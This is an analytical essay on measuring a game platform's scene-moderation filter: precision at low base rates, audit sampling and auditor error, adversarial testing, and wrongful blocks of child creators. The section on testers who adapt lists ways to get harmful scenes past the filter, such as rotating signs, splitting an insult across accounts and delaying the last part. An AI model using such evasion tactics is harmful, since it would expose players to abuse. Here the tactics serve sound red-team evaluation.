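Unlike some test sets, a real platform doesn't contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless scenes. Suppose a filter checks 83 million server instances a day, roughly the number implied by the most likely reading of Roblox's shutdown figures. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one instance in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

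| | Instances a day |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 8,300 |
| Harmful and flagged | 6,640 |
| Harmful and missed | 1,660 |
| Harmless but flagged | About 83,000 |

Precision is 6,640 / (6,640 + 83,000), or about 7%. If the platform closed every flagged server, about 13 out of 14 shutdowns would be mistakes.

The general formula, where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, is:

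Precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the platform can have only one false alarm for every nine correct flags, or about 738 false alarms a day. Across nearly 83 million harmless instances, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

An ordinary test set is too small to confirm a false-positive rate that low. Even if the filter approved all 3,000 harmless scenes in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.0009%, the team would need to test about 333,000 harmless scenes with no false alarms. It would have to collect most of them from live games.

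A filter with 7% precision could still be useful if people reviewed its flags. At 30 seconds each, reviewing about 90,000 flags a day would take 750 hours, or 94 people working eight-hour shifts. A second automatic check could reduce the number of flags to review. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, precision would rise to 88% and overall recall would fall to 72%. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

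### Trials on live games

A shadow trial, like the one Roblox ran for RM3, can show a filter's precision on live games. To estimate recall as well, the team has to audit a sample of the scenes that the filter didn't flag:

Estimated recall = harmful scenes flagged / (harmful scenes flagged + estimated harmful scenes missed)

In the example with 83 million instances, about one unflagged instance in 50,000 is harmful. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged instances would have an 82% chance of finding none of the harmful ones. The team might then report that it had found no misses, but as many as 0.03% of unflagged instances could still be harmful, which would mean about 24,900 misses and a recall of 21%.

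*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a system for estimating how many violations remain after automatic removal. These violations are rare enough that samples on many days contain none, so the system reports an upper limit instead of zero. A platform that finds no missed scenes in a sample should likewise report an upper limit on how many its filter missed.

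The team can find more misses by auditing risky places more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the picture-sharing site Pinterest does this. Software chooses popular and risky-looking items more often, then gives them less weight when calculating how common violations are. Using risk scores as well as popularity raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

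Suppose free-building games make up 1% of all instances, and a scene team audits one in 100 of their unflagged instances and one in 10,000 elsewhere. The team would check about 16,500 instances a day. Each harmful instance it finds in a building game represents 100, and each one elsewhere represents 10,000.

If 1,200 of the 1,660 misses are in building games, the team will usually find about 12 of them and none elsewhere. It will then estimate 1,200 misses and a recall of 85%, close to the true 80%. But about one day in 22, it will also find one elsewhere, and it will estimate 11,200 misses and a recall of 37%. Combining a month of audits would give a steadier result.

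Every instance must have some chance of selection, or the audit will never find misses in places that seem safe. If the team uses the filter's own score as the risk score, the audit will favour scenes that the filter almost flagged. A harmful combination of innocent parts may score very low, so the team should also use other signals, such as abuse reports or a game's building tools.

Abuse reports can't replace the audit. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations and confirmed reports from users.

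The auditors' own mistakes can overwhelm the estimate. If r is the share of harmful scenes that auditors recognise and f is the share of harmless scenes they wrongly call harmful, then:

Measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

An auditor who wrongly labels one harmless scene in 1,000 as harmful would produce about 16 false finds in the 16,500 checks. About eight would be outside building games, where each false find represents 10,000 instances. The team would then estimate about 84,000 misses and a recall of only 7%.

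Dobi and colleagues correct the measured rate with the formula (measured rate − f) / (r − f), where f is the false positive rate and r is the true positive rate, but this requires a very accurate value for f when harm is rare. When Pinterest's estimate changes unexpectedly, its policy experts recheck the finds that affect the estimate most. A team testing scenes has so few finds that a panel could recheck them all.

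Pinterest uses an AI model for most of the labelling, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. A platform could audit far more scenes this way. It should use a different model from the one in the filter, so that the two are less likely to miss the same combinations. People should also recheck a random share of the model's labels, including those for scenes it labelled harmless.

### Testers who adapt

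A fixed test can't show how well a filter works against someone who learns from each refusal. The chat users Kaushik and colleagues studied kept changing their spelling until a message got through, and a player can keep changing a scene in the same way.

The team should give some testers a goal, such as building an insult that other players can read, and let them try to get past the live filter on a closed server. These testers should receive the same notices as ordinary users. They might rotate a sign, split the insult's parts among several accounts, or wait an hour before adding the last part.

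A useful measure is the number of attempts a tester needs to get a harmful scene past the filter. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* uses a similar measure for generators. If attempts are independent, as in the earlier calculation for retries, a tester has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts when the filter has 90% recall, and within four when it has 80%. A tester who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

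The team can use the same calculation to test penalties. If a platform suspends an account after five blocked attempts, someone facing a filter with 90% recall has a 41% chance of getting a harmful scene through before being suspended. Suspending accounts sooner would lower that chance but punish more children whose scenes the filter wrongly blocked.

When the company updates the filter, it can rerun the old scenes to check whether the filter now misses anything it used to catch. To measure progress, it needs new testers and new combinations, because the developers may have fixed only the tricks they already knew about.

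### The cost to young creators

A false-positive rate for each scene understates how often a child gets blocked. A child making a game with Build may change it 40 times. If the platform checks every change and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, they have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^40), assuming the mistakes are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 4%. The team should report both the rate for each check and the share of harmless projects that the filter interrupts.

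False alarms may lead some creators to give up on a safer design. A developer who replied to Roblox's *Updates to Content Maturity and Compliance Moderation Policies* described removing all the blood and weapons from a game and sending players who moved at the wrong moment back to the start. According to the developer, Roblox still rejected the game's all-ages label three times, so the developer put the violence back and accepted a Mild label. This is one person's account, and the developer may not have been a child.

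Research on what parents value is only indirectly relevant. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Namvarpour et al., 2026) is based on interviews with ten American parents, nine of whom had a graduate or professional degree. The parents wanted AI to support children's imagination without taking control of their play. They were discussing AI as a play partner, but they might also object to a filter that silently replaces a child's monster with a friendlier one.

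None of this research measures whether children stop creating after a wrongful block. A platform could estimate this without deliberately blocking harmless scenes, by comparing children whose harmless scenes scored just below and just above the filter's threshold. Suppose the filter blocks scenes that score 0.80 or higher. Harmless scenes that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be very similar, but only those at 0.81 are blocked. If 60% of the children with scenes at 0.79 return to building within a week and only 45% of those with scenes at 0.81 do, the block probably caused most of the difference. The platform could repeat the comparison for each age group, since a nine-year-old may give up after a refusal that a teenager would appeal.
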